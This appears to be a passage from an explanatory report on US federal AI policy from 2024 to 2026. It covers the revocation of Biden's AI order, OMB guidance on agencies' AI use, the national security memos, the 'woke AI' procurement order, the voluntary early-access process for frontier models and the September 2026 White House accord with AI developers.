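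The House bill has gone further this time. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed to make the center permanent and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because he did not yet know how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts.

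The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026. Members added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that do AI research, which revives some of the concerns in Biden's memo. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since that vote.

Two broader proposals would give the government a larger role in checking AI companies. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make the center permanent and have it certify private auditors for large AI developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, went further in October 2026. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she called for NIST standards for frontier models, continuous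 testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits. Her committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal. Cantwell has published principles but no bill text, and is not involved in a separate AI bill that Senate Majority Leader John Thune says he is working on.

Allison Mollenkamp wrote both of Roll Call's 2026 stories on these proposals. Ratnam has no confirmed byline on a story about NIST or the institute.

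Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, and that the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress begins will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

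## How much of Biden's policy survived Trump's reversal?

When Roll Call reported on Biden's national security memo a week before the 2024 election, the people it interviewed disagreed about what a Trump victory would mean. Castro expected a new administration to "pull the plug" because the memo had grown out of an executive order that Trump had promised to repeal. Others saw a broad bipartisan consensus that the security agencies needed AI too much for a partisan dispute to stop them from adopting it. None of Ratnam's confirmed articles covers what happened next.

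In their 2024 platform, Republicans had argued for repealing Biden's AI order but did not name the provisions they objected to. They called the order "dangerous" and wrote that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. They wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Their complaint about innovation best fits the order's reporting requirement, and their complaint about ideology fits its sections on discrimination and civil rights.

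The case for keeping the safeguards was partly about security. Wallin told Roll Call that the parties agreed on the need to understand whether advanced models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Horowitz said that carrying out the memo would be "absolutely critical" whoever won. For civilian agencies, the argument was that they should have to check an algorithm before using it, because someone who loses a federal benefit to a faulty one has no other government to apply to, whereas a customer can leave a bank that uses bad software.

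### The revocation and the January 2025 order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, along with nearly 80 other Biden-era actions, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the order's tasks.

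Revoking Biden's order could not undo its completed one-time tasks, such as reports. But the order had also created continuing duties. The most important required companies to report on their most powerful models, and it ended with the order because the Commerce Department had not finalized its proposed reporting rule. The yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure also lost their basis in the order.

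Two orders from Biden's last weeks, one on building AI data centers and one on cybersecurity, initially stayed in force, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Trump amended the cybersecurity order in June 2025 but left much of it in place. In July he revoked the data center order and replaced it with his own order to speed up permits, according to Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025).

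On January 23, 2025, Trump signed a short replacement for Biden's AI order. He made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He gave OMB 60 days to revise its guidance and the White House 180 days to produce an action plan. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, quoted Trump's aim of removing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation."

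The Council on Foreign Relations thought Trump could keep the parts of Biden's policy that suited his goals, replace the policies with new ones, or repeal them without replacing them. He did all three. OMB kept most of its guidance for civilian agencies, Trump eventually replaced the national security memo, and nothing replaced the companies' reports for more than a year.

### The national security memo

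Castro was right that Trump would discard the memo, but it took more than 16 months. Revoking the order did not cancel the memo, which was a separate directive. Trump replaced the memo on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memo calls Biden's version outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates."

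The forecast of a consensus also proved right, at least for adoption. Biden had told the security agencies to adopt AI, and Trump told them to do it faster. Trump made bigger changes to the terms of adoption. According to Crowell & Moring, he gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons. He also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policies. Another provision, described in the fact sheet, is meant to prevent companies from disabling or modifying, without prior approval, an AI system that American forces depend on.

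EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected that Biden's memo had emphasized human rights, civil liberties and privacy, while Trump's gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. Trump did require AI use to be consistent with constitutional rights and privacy law, so the underlying legal limits remain. But EPIC's objection is reasonable, because an analyst with a new surveillance tool needs to know what to check before using it. Some of that guidance may still come, since Crowell & Moring noted that Trump told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

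Horowitz, who had stressed the importance of carrying out Biden's memo, co-wrote an assessment of its successor for the Council on Foreign Relations, titled *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. That title is more favorable than EPIC's description of a memo "removing guardrails." Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, went further and interpreted the memo, along with an order on advanced models that Trump had signed three days earlier, as a sign of a more cautious administration. That interpretation fits the order better than the memo, whose main purpose was to speed up adoption.

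### The OMB guidance of April 2025

OMB issued its revised guidance in two memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days late. One, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced the March 2024 guidance on using AI. The other, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, replaced a Biden memorandum from October 2024 on buying AI.

Anyone who expected the reversal to sweep away Biden's rules for agencies would have been surprised by how familiar the first memorandum looked.

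| Subject | 2024 guidance | April 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required in each agency | Required in each agency |
| Senior AI board at the 24 main agencies | Required | Required |
| Public list of AI uses | Every year | Every year |
| Uses needing extra checks | Two categories: affecting rights and affecting safety | One category: "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required |
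| Disparities between demographic groups | Agencies look for significant ones and reduce those that cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias | No separate duty, but impact assessments cover civil rights |
| Notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Required for uses affecting rights | Not required |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable | Not required |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required where appropriate |
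| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The veterans' hospital that wants software to flag tumors would still have to do most of the same work, because OMB still presumed that AI used to diagnose patients was high-impact. But OMB no longer expressly required the department to compare the tool's accuracy across demographic groups, tell patients that AI was involved or offer them a human alternative. A hospital could do all of this voluntarily, and civil rights law still applied. However, a department short of money could now skip the comparison and still comply with the guidance, even though the comparison might be the only way to discover that the tool misses tumors in some patients.

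The new deadline may have mattered as much as the deletions, because it gave agencies that had missed the first one 16 more months. Chief AI officers could still waive individual safeguards, and could now also exempt small, temporary pilot projects.

OMB's new wording also leans more toward promoting AI. The White House said that chief AI officers would be "change agents and AI advocates" rather than managers of bureaucracy. These officers also decide whether to waive a tool's safeguards, which can conflict with promoting it. Biden's guidance had the same conflict, because it asked the officers both to promote AI and to manage its risks.

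The memorandum on buying AI kept Biden's concern about agencies becoming dependent on one vendor. It told agencies to stop vendors from training publicly available models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent, and to favor American-made AI.

So much of Biden's policy survived partly because Trump and Congress had also shaped it. Trump had first told agencies to list their AI uses in a December 2020 order, and Congress later wrote the lists into law. Congress had also required OMB to issue some guidance, so Trump could change the rules for agencies but could not leave them without any. Congress had not written the companies' reports into law.

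### What the AI Action Plan asked of agencies

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's charter for a hearing on the plan (2026). *Experts React* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted over 100 recommendations. Kratsios traced the plan's origins to Trump's first term in a discussion at CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*.

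Some of the recommendations built on Biden's policies. The White House wanted to make the council of chief AI officers the main place for agencies to coordinate, and to give access to a frontier language model to every federal employee who could benefit from one. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Biden had ordered nearly the same thing in 2023, which supports Wallin's view that the parties agreed about biological threats.

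Other recommendations reversed Biden's priorities. The White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. It also asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend discretionary AI funds, which gives states a financial reason not to regulate. Most of these recommendations were not binding, so agencies generally did not have to act until they received further instructions.

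### The order on "woke AI"

The same day, in an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality," requires developers not to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump's examples of the problem included an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

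Agencies had to write the principles into new contracts. If a vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of shutting the system down.

One objection is that neutrality is hard to define and the government is a poor judge of it. Trump made a political judgment in the order itself when he named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers also tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so a company worried about a federal contract might change the answers the public gets.

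Trump wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Developers could comply by disclosing their instructions to the model, their specifications or their test results, and agencies were to avoid demanding model weights where feasible. Chilson, who had argued against Biden's reporting requirement, told the Associated Press that the order was fairly light because it allowed even an ideological agenda if the developer disclosed it.

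OMB's December 2025 guidance supports Chilson's reading. In it, OMB asked agencies to collect documents from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy and a model description, and to give users a way to report biased answers. In practice this is closer to a labeling rule than to censorship. The objection about pressure still has some merit, because a vendor can't be sure how a future official will interpret "neutrality," and losing a contract is expensive.

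Both presidents used the government's buying power against bias, but they meant different things by it. Biden's officials mainly worried about algorithms that treat one group of people worse than another, which an agency can measure by comparing error rates. Trump was concerned about political slant in chatbots' answers, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### Early access to advanced models

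For its first year, the second Trump administration showed little interest in checking private companies' models before release. That changed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how quickly AI could find weaknesses in computer networks. Trump planned to sign an order on the subject on May 21 but canceled the event because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*). He signed a new version on June 2 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

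Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* sets out the process:

1. Within 60 days, NIST, the White House science office, the government's cybersecurity agency and others establish classified tests of what models can do.
2. The National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."
3. The government encourages the developer of a covered model to give it access 30 days before release, and to give some operators of critical infrastructure limited early access.
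4. The Treasury Department runs a voluntary clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate.

An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. Trump also barred agencies from requiring a license or advance approval for AI products, which rules out the kind of agency Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models.

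The June order therefore restored part of what Trump had revoked, in a different form. Biden required companies to report to the government. Trump only asks for their cooperation, but he asks for the model itself rather than documents, which is more useful to a tester who doubts the company's results. Trump's threshold is also better in principle, because the National Security Agency is supposed to look at what a model can do, while Biden's interim rule relied on the amount of computing used in training, a rough stand-in for danger. However, a developer can count its own computing but can't check its model against a classified test.

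Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction," and welcomed that it was voluntary. It is less clear how voluntary it has been in practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC story from July, cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter to report that officials had begun deciding which companies and organizations could use the newest models. The story also said that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

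Both accounts could be true. The government may have no formal power of approval and still get its way, because few AI companies want to refuse a request from an administration that is also a customer. Outsiders have little way to find out. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the new process were confidential. The reports required by Biden's order were confidential too, but the order made public which companies had to file them and on what subjects.

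Staffing was again a problem. Trump told the government's personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, a recruitment program that began in December 2025. According to Defense One, the program had brought in just 10 people by late May.

### The September 2026 accord

Trump returned to voluntary pledges on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) described its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, so that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor then assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

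All of the six companies except xAI had also signed Biden's pledges in 2023. The new accord goes further in one respect, since a board committee and an outside auditor give people other than the developers a reason to look for problems. But Trump called it "morally binding," and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Biden followed his pledges with the reporting duty within months. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start."

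Trump signed his order on the term "super intelligence" the same day. The order changed little of substance because the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Kratsios had 60 days, or until November 28, to draft a proper definition for Congress.
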